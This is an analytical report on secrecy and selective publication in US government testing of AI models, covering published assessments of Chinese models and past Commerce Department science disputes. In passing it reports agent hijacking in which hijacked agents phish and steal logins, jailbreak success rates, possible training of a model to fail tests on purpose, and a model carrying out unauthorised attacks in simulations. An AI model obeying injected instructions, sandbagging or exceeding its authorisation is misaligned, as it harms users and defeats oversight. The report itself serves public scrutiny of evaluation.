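Detailed results can help attackers. If testers found that a named model could break into a particular kind of controller used in water plants, criminals who read the report would learn which model to use and what to attack, perhaps before the plants had fixed the flaw. The NSA may also compare a model's methods with foreign hacking operations or with software flaws that the government has not disclosed, and publishing such a comparison would reveal what the agency knows.

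Hiding the test itself also helps keep solutions out of a model's training data, where they would raise its score even if its ability hadn't improved. A developer who knew the tasks could also train a model to fail them and stay below the threshold. But the order allows the government to share assessments with developers, who have the strongest reason to cheat this way, so hiding the threshold from everyone else does little to prevent it.

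How much a published test result would help an attacker depends on how detailed it is. A step-by-step transcript could be dangerous, but it is hard to see how a criminal could use the figure NIST reported in 2024, that o1 had solved 45% of a set of public hacking challenges. The risk of publishing transcripts doesn't justify withholding scores like this one.

Confidentiality may also persuade developers to share more, including unreleased models, versions without safeguards and details of their training. This is plausible, and even the institute's earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency about testing, according to the Congressional Research Service. But the institutes published an unflattering result about Anthropic's safeguards in November 2024, and Anthropic later renegotiated its agreement instead of ending it. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and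 xAI signed agreements before the reported halt. This is only weak evidence that regular publication wouldn't drive them away, because published results on American models had by then become so rare that the companies may have seen little risk.

The main drawback of secrecy is that it makes mistakes harder to catch. Readers could spot the conflicting scores in the o1 report only because it was public. A mistake in a classified test could decide whether a model gets a review at all. Suppose the secret threshold were 20 correct out of 40 tasks. A model that would solve 45% of such tasks in the long run would reach the threshold by luck nearly one time in three, and one that would solve 55% would miss it about one time in five. Outside statisticians who knew the number of tasks could point out this problem and ask for more tasks.

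As the Federation of American Scientists argues, nobody outside the process checks an agency that both sets the standard and applies it. Cleared staff at other agencies can catch some errors, and the NSA has many capable specialists, but an NSA director who had chosen a poor threshold would have to admit the mistake to correct it.

The NSA also has a stake in the models it judges. Three days after signing the order, Trump issued a memorandum directing national security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models "broadly available to national security professionals", according to the Congressional Research Service. An agency that wants to use a model may be reluctant to annoy its developer, or may exaggerate the model's danger to get access first. There is no public evidence that the NSA has done either, but secrecy leaves the public with no good way to find out.

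Another objection concerns competition. The three developers that commented on the draft know far more about the rules than a small company that might build a covered model next year. Stan (2026) makes this an argument about market power in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* and notes that the White House largely left open-source developers out of the preview. A coalition from the left and right has asked for the framework to be published. Nolan describes a similar worry among critics that Washington may be deciding "who gets a head start". Deana El-Mallawany, Protect Democracy's lead lawyer in the case, told Marcus that secret criteria are "fertile ground for corruption and autocratic abuse" and lead to mistakes that more openness could prevent.

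The public also can't check official reassurances. If the White House announced that it had tested a model and found no serious problem, a hospital's security team would not know whether the testing had lasted two days or 30, or how close the model had come to the threshold. Critics quoted by Ars Technica feared that the order would produce only "performative reassurances".

A change of administration makes the secrecy a bigger problem. A new president would inherit the classified results and could release them, so the findings wouldn't be lost. But a new NSA director could double the threshold without outsiders knowing, let alone knowing whether the reason was better evidence or a favour to a company. If the threshold were published, they could at least demand an explanation.

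### Middle courses

Budd's letter proposes a middle ground between publishing everything and publishing nothing. He supports the NSA's role and praises its expertise, but asks the White House to let the institute publish its research "to the extent possible". He argues that published findings help other researchers and discourage businesses from using unsafe Chinese models.

One option is to publish a summary with the dangerous details removed. It could give the model and version, the subjects tested, the number of tasks, the overall score with its margin of error, and how long the testers had access. UK AISI partly did this in 2024 when it disclosed that it was withholding its biology results on o1. The August framework would be even easier to release this way, since the White House could remove the classified threshold and publish the rest without changing the order. The Federation of American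 Scientists also suggests that NIST publish criteria for trusted partners, based on what the partners do.

Redacted documents are informative only if the people redacting them want readers to learn something. The blacked-out pages that officials sent Protect Democracy technically counted as a release. Requiring every summary to include a fixed list of items would give officials less room to withhold information this way.

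Delayed release would suit many results better than permanent secrecy. When testers find a way round a model's safeguards, they could give the developer the 90 days that security researchers usually allow for a fix before publishing. A model's general hacking ability can't be fixed this way, because removing it would make the model less useful to defenders. But the case for keeping those test results secret weakens as other models catch up. Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman, wrote in an August letter that Chinese models were potentially three to six months behind the leading American ones. Once attackers can download a model with the same ability, keeping a six-month-old score secret protects very little, because they can measure the ability themselves.

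The release date has to be set before anyone knows the result. If officials can extend the delay whenever they like, they can hold a report back until after an election or a product launch and say they are being cautious. They could still ask for more time, but they should have to give a written reason and a new date.

Testers can also publish their methods while keeping the test items secret. UK AISI did roughly this with its private hacking challenges in 2024. NIST's new platform also uses exclusive data to grade models, according to Kelley, and the agency's draft AI 200-2 describes a four-stage method for designing evaluations. The government could publish the classified hacking test's scoring rules, the number and types of its tasks, and a few retired examples.

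With this information, outsiders could check whether the test was well designed, but not whether officials had applied it honestly. To help with that, the agency could publish a digital fingerprint of the hidden tasks before testing begins. The fingerprint is a short code produced by running the tasks through a standard mathematical function, and changing even one task would produce a different code. A cleared auditor working for a later administration could then confirm that nobody had replaced the hard tasks with easy ones after seeing the results.

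## Published tests of Chinese models and the problem of selective release

The US institute has published almost nothing on American models since 2024 but has reported regularly on Chinese ones. It released five assessments of Chinese open-weight models between September 2025 and July 2026, and an assessment of GLM-5.3 after mid-August. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, America's AI Action Plan directs the institute to publish evaluations of leading Chinese models. NIST mentions no such instruction for American ones. The joint test with UK AISI in July 2026 also covered a Chinese model, Kimi K3, so it was not an exception to the reported halt on American results.

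| Model tested | Developer | Published | American models in the main comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | DeepSeek | September 30, 2025 | GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss, Opus 4 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Moonshot AI | December 12, 2025 | GPT-5, Opus 4, gpt-oss |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek | May 1, 2026 | GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 mini, Opus 4.6 |
| GLM-5.2 | Z.ai | July 17, 2026 | Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 |
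| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | July 23, 2026 | Not named |

OpenAI makes the GPT and gpt-oss models, and Anthropic makes Opus and Mythos.

### From DeepSeek to GLM-5.2

For the first assessment, staff ran the DeepSeek and American models on 19 benchmarks, some public and some the institute had built with universities and other agencies. The best American model outscored the DeepSeek models on almost every test of ability. Its lead was widest in hacking and software engineering, where it solved over 20% more tasks than V3.1, DeepSeek's best model. They scored about the same in general knowledge. In a table CAISI published that December, V3.1 scored 89.0% on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test, and the best American model scored 90.2%.

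Agents built on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times more likely to be hijacked than agents built on leading American models. In a simulation, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details. When staff used a common jailbreak, R1-0528 answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. DeepSeek's models also repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party claims as the American models did. GPT-5 mini cost 35% less on average than the best DeepSeek model for the same results, according to Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025).

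CAISI described Kimi K2 Thinking as the most capable Chinese model at its release but "only a modest improvement" on V3.1, particularly in hacking and mathematics. The scores support this only in part. The two models tied at 40.0% on Cybench, a set of public hacking challenges, but K2 Thinking scored 50.5% on CVE-Bench, another hacking benchmark, while V3.1 scored 36.7%. K2 Thinking also beat every American model in the table on one of the two mathematics tests. CAISI published all the scores, so readers can judge whether "modest" is fair. The model agreed with about 26% of party talking points when asked in Chinese and 7% in English. CAISI warned against comparing these figures with the September ones because it had added questions.

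CAISI (2026) combined scores on nine benchmarks to estimate that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the American frontier. The method comes from educational testing, where examiners have to compare students who answered questions of different difficulty. It gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ. The chance that the model solves the task is σ(θ − δ), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). Staff find the values that best fit all the scores, then look up when American models reached the same ability as DeepSeek's model.

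CAISI reports ability in points, and each additional 400 points multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by ten. V4 Pro got 800 and GPT-5.5 got 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds on any given task are about 14 times as high (10^(460/400)). If V4 Pro solves a task half the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93% of the time.

DeepSeek's own results had put V4 Pro level with American models that were only two months old. CAISI said it had committed to its benchmarks in advance rather than choosing them based on the results. It also reported that V4 Pro was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks, ranging from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive. An official who wanted to publish only good news about American companies would have had a reason to omit the price comparison.

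CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rates the model as similar overall to GPT-5.2, which was six months older, and similar in hacking to Opus 4.6, which was four months older. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious hacking requests, but it never refused in ten test tasks where staff had it build working attacks. It also answered more of the sensitive biology questions than the American models did. However, none of 31 publicly known hijacking attacks worked on it. CAISI adds that anyone who runs an open-weight model can remove its safeguards, so prompt-based tests show only the minimum a determined person could get from it.

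The British institute, UK AISI, tested GLM-5.2 on its own hacking tasks and got a similar result. In its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, GLM-5.2 matches Opus 4.6 on short tasks and the older Opus 4.5 on long simulated attacks, which puts it four to seven months behind the frontier. The two institutes work closely together, so this isn't fully independent confirmation, but the agreement between their results would be hard to explain if American officials had altered the hacking scores.

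CAISI (2026) completed the GLM-5.2 assessment on July 8 and released it on July 17. The text gives Z.ai's market value "as of July 17", so someone edited it after July 8, if only to update that figure.

### What Kimi K3's 32.2% measures

*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) followed six days later. Its most quoted result is K3's score on a benchmark called ExploitBench, which The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* gives as 32.2%. Leading American models averaged 76.2%, and GLM-5.2 scored 24.4%. K3 didn't gain full control of any target, though a reader could easily take its score to mean that it broke into a third of them.

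Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University built ExploitBench from 41 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. For each flaw, the model gets a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixes it, and has to build the most powerful attack it can. CAISI explains the scoring in its GLM-5.2 assessment. A model can earn up to 16 flags for each flaw, from simple steps such as reaching the faulty code and crashing the program up to arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the target. The score is the percentage of available flags that the model captures. If every flaw offers all 16, there are 656 flags, and K3 captured about 211, compared with an average of 500 for the American models.

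K3 achieved arbitrary code execution on none of the 41 flaws, while the American models averaged 20, or 49%. Arbitrary code execution matters most to an attacker, and the gap there is wider than the headline scores suggest. But K3 may still be able to do it occasionally, because a model that succeeded on 7% of such flaws would fail on all 41 about one time in 20.

The other test was a simulated company network called "The Last Ones", with about 20 computers and an attack path of 32 steps that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, and the best American models reached 28.5. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The institutes concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended business systems on its own if somebody told it to and gave it initial access. They also noted that the simulation is easier than a real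 network because it has no active defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms, and a path to the end that its designers built in.

The institutes described the whole assessment as preliminary. Moonshot had not yet released K3's weights, and the way the model was hosted limited which tests the institutes could run. K3's overall hacking rating is therefore based only on ExploitBench.

The institutes did not name the American models or say how many they averaged. CAISI had named models the week before, when it published ExploitBench scores of 57.2% for Mythos Preview, 40.7% for GPT-5.5 and 38.1% for Opus 4.8. No average of those three could reach 76.2%, so the institutes must have used other models, a different set-up, or both, but readers cannot tell which without the names and settings. GLM-5.2's score also rose from 21.4% to 24.4% between the two publications, more than three times CAISI's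 stated error of 0.9 points. In August, Z.ai reported a score of 78.0% for Anthropic's newer Mythos 5, according to KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate*.

The institutes lead with how far K3 trails the American models, while TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* leads with the one complete attack from the same results. That attack is probably the more useful finding for a company with a poorly defended network, since Moonshot has now released the weights.

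### Criticisms of the tests

The 2025 DeepSeek assessment drew some of the harshest criticism. In *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, Hartford, who makes uncensored AI models, called it "a political hit piece disguised as science" and complained that the institute had not compared DeepSeek with other open models, such as Meta's Llama. That complaint is only partly right, because the comparison included gpt-oss, an open-weight American model. But the most dramatic security figure, on hijacking, does come from a comparison with leading American models.

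Such comparisons also depend on how staff set up the models. For its GLM-5.2 safeguard tests, CAISI ran the American models with their developers' extra filters on, as customers get them, and the Chinese models without added filters, as someone who had downloaded the weights would run them. This is a fair test of what each user gets by default, but a poor guide for a company that plans to run a Chinese model behind its own filters.

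Hartford also argued that the assessment failed to distinguish between using DeepSeek's app, which sends data to China, and running the weights locally, which does not. The distinction is important for privacy, and Hartford is right that the institute presented no evidence of a hidden backdoor in the weights. But running a model locally doesn't protect it from hijacking. An agent on a company's own server can still hand over the company's passwords if it obeys an instruction in a malicious email.

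Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#21)*, raised a more technical objection to the V4 Pro assessment, pointing out that three of the nine benchmarks account for most of the gap. GPT-5.5 led V4 Pro by 33 to 39 percentage points on those three and by no more than seven on the other six. One of the three is private to CAISI, and for another, CAISI tested V4 Pro on only some of the tasks and estimated the rest. CAISI also weighted five subjects equally, although two of them had only one benchmark for V4 Pro. If those weights apply to V4 Pro's nine results alone, the three benchmarks account for half of the total weight.

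CAISI has a reasonable defence. Both models score 90% or more on four of the other six benchmarks, so those tests can't show which is better. Keeping tasks private also keeps the answers out of training data. Brand and Lambert cite an index by the research group Epoch AI that puts the gap at three to seven months since the release of DeepSeek's R1. CAISI's estimate is eight months, so the dispute is over a few months. Brand thinks open models are closer to the frontier than Lambert does.

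They also objected that CAISI gives every model the same simple software for using tools, although developers train their models to work with more elaborate software. Identical conditions are fair in one sense, but they can handicap a model that needs different ones. CAISI does make some allowances. It used Z.ai's own prompt for the mathematics tests, without which GLM-5.2 would have scored 5–10% lower, and it reproduced some of Z.ai's published results to check that it was running the model properly. UK AISI made less effort to get the most out of open models and acknowledged that it had probably underestimated them slightly.

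Price comparisons depend even more on the choice of rival. CAISI looked for an American model with similar ability and a similar price per token (the unit of text that developers charge for), and only GPT-5.4 mini qualified. V4 Pro's advantage over that model was moderate. UK AISI compared V4 Pro with Opus 4.5 on hacking tasks that both models always solved, and V4 Pro cost $0.28 per task while Opus 4.5 cost $12.50. Both comparisons can be right, but a reader who saw only CAISI's would find Chinese models much less attractive than a reader who saw only UK AISI's.

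Politicians' use of the results is separate from how staff obtained them. In NIST's announcement of the DeepSeek results, Commerce Secretary Lutnick said that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted". "Dominates" overstates a one-point lead in general knowledge, though it fits the security results better. NIST's pages on the four later assessments include no statement from him, which makes them easier to read as measurements. In Congress, Representative Darin LaHood hoped the DeepSeek report would win support for a bill to ban DeepSeek from government devices. The hijacking results are a reasonable argument for such a ban, but they concern a specific weakness, and GLM-5.2 later resisted the same kind of attack much better. A rule that set a minimum score would distinguish between the two models on that basis, which a ban by brand or country can't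 do.

Officials were more closely involved in the case of Kimi K3. The Decoder reports that Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, had recently publicly accused Moonshot of training K3 on the outputs of Fable, an Anthropic model. It suggests that this could explain K3's weak hacking scores, since Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking answers and the copied data would lack them. The evidence is thin, because a developer that hadn't trained its model for hacking would get the same pattern. Lutnick had reportedly asked Kratsios to help manage the institute, so Kratsios had some authority over one of the two bodies testing Moonshot's model. Nothing suggests that he influenced the result, and the British institute's part in the test makes that less likely.

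### Accurate results, selectively published

These criticisms are reasons to interpret the scores carefully, but none of them shows that a score is false. Better testing can't solve the separate problem of choosing which tests to publish, because the published reports can all be accurate and still mislead as a collection.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an institute completes 100 tests, 30 of which find serious problems, and that officials release 90% of the reassuring results but only 40% of the troubling ones.

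| Invented example | Published | Unpublished | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reassuring | 63 | 7 | 70 |
| Troubling | 12 | 18 | 30 |
| Total | 75 | 25 | 100 |

Officials withhold 60% of the troubling results and 10% of the reassuring ones. Of the 75 published results, 12 (16%) are troubling, so a reader who took them as typical would think that serious trouble was about half as common as it is. Of the 25 unpublished results, 18 (72%) are troubling. Officials are six times as likely to withhold a troubling result as a reassuring one, so the odds that a result is troubling rise from 3 to 7 among all results to 18 to 7 among the unpublished ones.

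Suppose officials withhold the same share, w, of both kinds of result. The chance that an unpublished result is troubling is then 0.3w / (0.3w + 0.7w). The w cancels, leaving the 30% a reader would have assumed before, whether officials withhold a quarter of the results or all of them. A complete halt therefore deprives the public of every finding without giving anyone a reason to suspect a particular model.

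Readers can also use the 72% figure only if they know that a model was tested. Suppose an institute picks 100 of 200 models at random to test and keeps the list secret. The public then sees no result for 125 models, of which 100 were never tested and 25 had their results withheld. Of those 25, 18 had troubling results, and about 30 of the untested models would have had them too. The chance that a model with no published result has, or would have had, a troubling one is now 48 in 125, or 38%, not far above the 30% for all models. By hiding which models it has tested, an institute can remove most of the warning that readers would otherwise take from a missing result.

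The public record shows the US institute choosing which results to publish by the developer's nationality. Officials know the nationality before testing begins, so publishing results for Chinese models and withholding those for American ones doesn't in itself distort the results for either group. If that were the only rule, the lack of a published result for a new American model wouldn't indicate how it performed, and the published assessments of Chinese models would be a fair sample of those the institute tests.

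The rule distorts the comparison between the two countries, because American models appear in these publications mainly as the standard that Chinese models fall short of. An American model's score of 76.2% at building attacks on a browser would be alarming in a report about that model, but in a report about Kimi K3 it looks like a national lead. The risks do differ, because developers of closed models can monitor and block users. The protection this gives depends on how well American safeguards withstand skilled attackers, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's safeguards often failed to do so in the joint tests of 2024.

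Outsiders also can't confirm that nationality alone decides which models get a published report. CAISI used scores from 35 models to draw its chart of overall ability, far more than it has written reports about. Some are Chinese models, such as Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, that appear in another model's assessment but have no report of their own on NIST's list. The most likely reason is that staff write up the models that lead the field. The published reports include some results that are awkward for Washington, such as V4 Pro's price and GLM-5.2's resistance to hijacking. These results are evidence against the idea that officials release only what suits them, although they come from reports that officials chose to release.

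### Announcements, registers and release rules

The simplest remedy is to announce a test before its result is known. In July 2026, UK AISI said it intended to test Kimi K3 on the same basis as GLM-5.2 once the weights were public. The preliminary joint assessment came out before then, and the institutes updated it on August 12. As of late October, UK AISI listed no separate post on K3. The update may have covered the planned work, or other projects may have taken priority. Because the institute announced its plan, anyone can ask what happened to the test.

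An institute will find it harder to announce tests of unreleased models in advance, because a model's existence may be a trade secret. But it can always announce tests of open-weight models, and developers sometimes give it an obvious opportunity. When Z.ai launched GLM-5.3, it held back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safety controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). An institute could have used those two weeks to say which tests it would run and when it would report.

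A public register of tests would go further. Medicine faced the same problem when drug companies published their successful trials and withheld the others, and since 2005 leading medical journals have required researchers to register a trial before enrolling patients. An AI institute could open an entry when it first gets access to a model, listing the subjects it will test and the date by which it will decide whether to publish. The entry could identify an unreleased model by a code number until the developer announces it. If a test is classified, the register could show only that it took place and which agency has the result.

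A register is useful even to readers who don't know how officials choose which results to publish. In the invented example, it would show 100 tests and 75 published results, 12 of them troubling. The 25 missing results could all be reassuring or all be troubling, so the true share of troubling results must be between 12% and 37%. The true figure of 30% falls inside that range, although the published results alone suggest 16%. The range widens as officials withhold more. If only five of 40 results were public, roughly the US institute's position by May 2026, the range would span more than 87 percentage points, and readers could see from the register that they knew almost nothing about the true share.

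Managers could still evade a register by running an informal trial first and registering only the tests that looked safe. The entry should therefore be opened when testers get access to the model, before anyone has scored any tasks. A register also can't reveal tests that managers decided never to begin.

Release rules would address the choice of which evaluations to publish. CAISI already fixes a report's benchmarks before seeing the scores. It could also commit in advance to what it will publish, for example a summary for every leading open-weight model, regardless of country or result. Speed matters too, because an accurate assessment held back for half a year may describe a gap that has since closed. Z.ai reported that GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, two months after it released a model that the institutes scored at 24.4%.

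Joint publication with another government, as with the Kimi K3 assessment, makes a result harder to suppress. But it protects only the tests that both governments agree to run, and the partner may have its own reasons not to publish. UK AISI tested open-weight models through much of 2025 and didn't publish its analysis of the gap until July 2026. UK AISI also depends on American companies for access to their unreleased models.

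A foreign institute that publishes independently may be a more useful check. UK AISI has released hacking evaluations of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, and in September 2026 it reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than the company's earlier models. The US institute has not published its own report on any of the three. If it kept a register of tests, readers could at least see whether it had tested these models.

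## Earlier political disputes over Commerce Department science, and the rules that followed

NIST had trouble over product tests long before AI, and an early case involved the selective release of results. In 1942 the National Bureau of Standards, as NIST was called until 1988, tested a waterproofing paint called Aquella. According to *Testing Can Be Troublesome*, a chapter of the agency's official history, staff rated two painted walls "excellent" and two "good" in their first report. By the following summer they rated three of the walls good and one poor. A New York City board published the first report in full, left out the second and approved the paint.

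When two magazines then praised Aquella, the bureau's director wrote to correct them, and more than 20,000 people requested copies of his letter. In 1946 the Commerce Secretary, Henry Wallace, retracted the letter after Georgia's governor spoke up for would-be distributors. The bureau instead mailed out a summary of its measurements, which nobody had ever disputed.

### The battery additive AD-X2

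In 1947 a California businessman, Jess Ritchie, began selling a powder called AD-X2 that he said could double or triple the life of a car battery. The bureau had been warning the public since 1931 that such additives did not work. Ritchie asked for an exemption, the bureau declined, and his supporters started writing to Congress. The American Physical Society's *In AD-X2 Controversy, Allen Astin and APS Defend Federal Science* (APS News, 2024) describes the dispute in detail.

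The bureau tested AD-X2 and found no measurable effect. By early 1952, 29 members of Congress had contacted the bureau about the powder. Allen Astin, the new director, agreed to one more test and supervised it himself, using a procedure that Ritchie had said was sure to show the powder's merits. Astin later testified that even Ritchie couldn't tell the treated batteries from the untreated ones. Ritchie then got a Senate committee to back another test at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. That test was inconclusive, but Ritchie advertised it as a success.

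President Eisenhower had campaigned on helping small business, and his Commerce Secretary, Sinclair Weeks, sided with Ritchie. Weeks asked for Astin's resignation on March 24, 1953, and announced it a week later at a Senate hearing. Martin (2025), a historian of science, recounts that Weeks accused the bureau of prejudice against the product. According to the summary of another study by Martin, Weeks also wanted friendlier leadership at the bureau.

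The reaction surprised Weeks. Nearly 400 of the bureau's scientists said they would leave with Astin, dozens of scientific societies protested, and newspapers that had supported Ritchie changed sides. Weeks let Astin stay temporarily and agreed that the National Academy of Sciences, a body outside his control, would make the final judgment on the tests. That autumn the Academy upheld the bureau's work without reservation. Weeks reinstated Astin fully, and he ran the bureau until 1969.

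The bureau's victory was incomplete. Weeks never officially accepted that it was right about AD-X2, and the government lifted its fraud order against Ritchie despite the bureau's findings. The official history also lists the affair as one of the reasons for moving 2,000 of the bureau's staff to new military laboratories. The dispute arose from the bureau's testing for regulators, which cost about $25,000 in 1952, or 0.05% of its budget.

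Astin had no integrity policy to protect him, but other people could check his result with some batteries and a packet of powder, and the government needed to keep his colleagues. The US institute is less protected in both respects. Outsiders can't repeat a test on a model that its developer has not released, and if a few dozen testers threatened to resign, an administration that disliked their findings might let them leave.

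The bureau was also more cautious than the institute about naming products. Astin told the Senate that the bureau named brands in its publications only with the manufacturers' consent. The institute's reports on Chinese models name the model and the developer, which makes the reports more useful to buyers but gives more people a reason to dispute them.

### A random-number standard and the NSA

Computers need random numbers to make encryption keys, and an eavesdropper who can predict the numbers can work out the keys. In 2006 NIST published a standard, SP 800-90, with four methods for generating random numbers. One of these, Dual_EC_DRBG, came from the NSA, which both protects American communications and breaks foreign codes.

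The method uses two fixed points, P and Q, on an elliptic curve, a kind of curve whose points can be added together. Adding P to itself s times gives a new point, sP. This is easy to compute, but nobody knows a practical way to work backwards from P and sP to s. The generator keeps a secret number s. At each step it does the following:

1. It computes sP and takes that point's x-coordinate as the new s.
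2. It computes sQ with the new s and outputs most of that point's x-coordinate.

This is safe only if nobody knows how P and Q are related. If whoever chose them knows a number d for which P = dQ, that person can take one output, work out the point sQ and multiply it by d. Since d(sQ) = s(dQ) = sP, the result is the point whose x-coordinate will be the generator's next secret number. They can then predict every later output. The generator leaves 16 bits out of each output, so they have to try about 65,000 possibilities, which a computer can do quickly.

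Two Microsoft cryptographers pointed this out publicly in 2007. The NSA had supplied the P and Q in the standard, and nobody outside the agency could tell whether it had kept d. NIST left the method in place. According to a timeline by the NIST cryptographer John Kelsey (2015), it did not advise people to stop using the method until autumn 2013, after news reports based on documents leaked by the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden.

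NIST's director then asked the agency's standing outside advisers, the Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology (VCAT), to review how it makes such standards. VCAT recruited seven experts, including Ron Rivest, a co-inventor of RSA encryption, and Vint Cerf of Google. The law on federal advisory committees prevented the seven from issuing a joint report, so each wrote a separate one. VCAT's *NIST Cryptographic Standards and Guidelines Development Process* (2014) includes all seven reports and the minutes of the meetings.

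The experts said NIST ignored warnings as early as 2006 because it had too little expertise of its own and trusted the NSA too much, according to Computerworld's *Overreliance on the NSA led to weak crypto standard, NIST advisers find* (2014). VCAT recommended that NIST hire more cryptographers, hold open competitions for new standards and keep better records. The law requires NIST to consult the NSA. VCAT accepted that NIST might want the agency's advice but insisted that NIST "must be in a position to assess it and reject it when warranted".

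The review could not determine whether the NSA had planted a back door in Dual_EC_DRBG, because its terms covered NIST's procedures but not the NSA's. VCAT thought NIST had reconstructed events in good faith, as thoroughly as the surviving records and the time allowed. NIST removed Dual_EC_DRBG from the standard in 2015, nine years after publishing it and eight years after the public warning.

### Hurricane Dorian

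On September 1, 2019, President Trump tweeted that Hurricane Dorian would most likely hit Alabama and several other states harder than expected. The same day, the National Weather Service's office in Birmingham tweeted that "Alabama will NOT see any impacts from #Dorian", and the storm did miss the state. The Weather Service belongs to the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), which, like NIST, is part of the Commerce Department.

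Four days later Mick Mulvaney, the acting White House chief of staff, emailed Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross and asked for "a correction or an explanation or both". The Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of NOAA's September 6, 2019, Statement About Hurricane Dorian Forecasts* (2020) reconstructs what followed. Officials set out to write a timeline of the forecasts but ended up drafting a public statement, the day Ross and his chief of staff were travelling from Greece to Turkey. Ross and Mulvaney approved the text, and NOAA issued it unsigned, rebuking the Birmingham office for speaking "in absolute terms" that did not match the probabilities in the forecasts.

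The statement could have been literally accurate and still misleading. Suppose a forecast gives one corner of a state a 5% chance of strong winds. A scientist writing a paper should report the 5%, but a forecaster answering calls from people asking whether to leave home can reasonably tell them no. The Inspector General found that the forecasters had acted properly, but did not judge the science. The forecasters were answering worried residents, and there was no evidence that they had seen the president's tweet.

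The Inspector General, an internal watchdog with some independence from the Secretary, opened an inquiry the next day and told NOAA to preserve its documents, but one NOAA employee deleted relevant text messages. The report said that leaders at several weather offices got so many calls that they had to switch off their phones and lost touch with emergency managers. It also warned that forecasters might hold back in future and that the public might trust them less.

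The Inspector General sent the report to Ross on June 26, 2020, and planned to post it three days later. Government Executive's *IG* (2020) states that she then accused the department of having "delayed, thwarted and effectively estopped" the release of her full findings, which the department denied. The report came out on July 9, according to CNN's *Watchdog blasts Commerce Department for siding with Trump* (2020).

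*Commerce IG Slams Department Officials for Sharpiegate, Congress Wants Answers* explains that a separate study, commissioned by NOAA, found that its acting head, Neil Jacobs, and a second official had broken the agency's scientific integrity policy. That policy applied only to NOAA's people, so it covered the officials who gave in to the pressure but not Mulvaney or Ross, who had applied it. Jacobs kept his post, and in 2025 Trump nominated him to run NOAA again.

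### Overruled results and trusted mistakes

Astin and the Birmingham forecasters were right, and their superiors overruled them. There is no sign that any politician was involved in the Dual_EC_DRBG case. NIST staff approved a flawed design because they trusted the NSA, which had supplied it.

The Astin and Dual_EC_DRBG cases called for different safeguards, since more cryptographers would not have saved Astin's job and a ban on political interference would not have fixed Dual_EC_DRBG. Scientists who are protected from politicians still need colleagues who can tell them, and a partner agency, when they are wrong. The US institute is vulnerable to both problems because the Secretary can dismiss its head at will and its small staff borrows hacking specialists from the NSA.

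Outside reviewers helped in all three cases, but only after the damage was done. The quickest warning came in 2007 from the two cryptographers, who could examine the design without permission because NIST had published it in full. A correction still depended on NIST, which took six years to act on the warning.

### What NIST's own rules forbid

NIST has had a scientific integrity programme since 2011. *Scientific Integrity Program*, an internal NIST order from March 2024, would have covered nearly everything that happened to Astin. It requires NIST to ensure that nobody suppresses or alters findings for political purposes, and NIST's clearance procedures must "expressly forbid censorship, unreasonable delay, and suppression". Leaders may set research priorities, but they should not use that power to suppress findings that could hurt a company.

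The order defines political interference to include interference "motivated by political considerations", whoever does it. A career official who holds back a report for fear of the next administration can therefore break the rule even if no politician asked them to.

Anyone can complain, including people who did not witness the breach. NIST's scientific integrity officer assesses the complaint first, and the associate director for laboratory programmes, who appoints that officer, normally decides the case. If the complaint concerns the director's office, NIST must pass it to the Commerce Department's integrity officer or to an outside organisation. A successful complaint should lead to a corrected scientific record and administrative action against those responsible. The order does not explicitly give anyone the power to publish a report over the director's objection.

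One unusually well-designed clause requires the integrity officer to publish an annual report with the number of inquiries and investigations, and bars NIST's leaders from editing its substance. Outsiders can at least learn from the report whether people are complaining.

It is unclear how much of the 2024 order still applies. In May 2025 Trump directed agencies to return to their scientific integrity policies of January 19, 2021, the last full day of his first term, until they had written new ones. The Interior Department, for example, returned to a 2014 policy, according to the US Geological Survey's page *2024 National Tribal Consultation DOI Scientific Integrity Policy*. The equivalent for NIST would be its *Scientific Integrity* (2019), which applies to employees and associates "engaged in scientific activities". The 2024 version also names political appointees and managers who use scientific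 information in their decisions. Few of them do any science, but they are the people most likely to stop a report.

NIST's public web page, updated in August 2025, fits the older approach. It defines scientific integrity as professional practice, honesty and objectivity. The 2024 definition also included "transparency" and called protection from inappropriate influence a hallmark of integrity. The page still commits NIST to keeping research free from political allegiances.

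### The Commerce Department's rules

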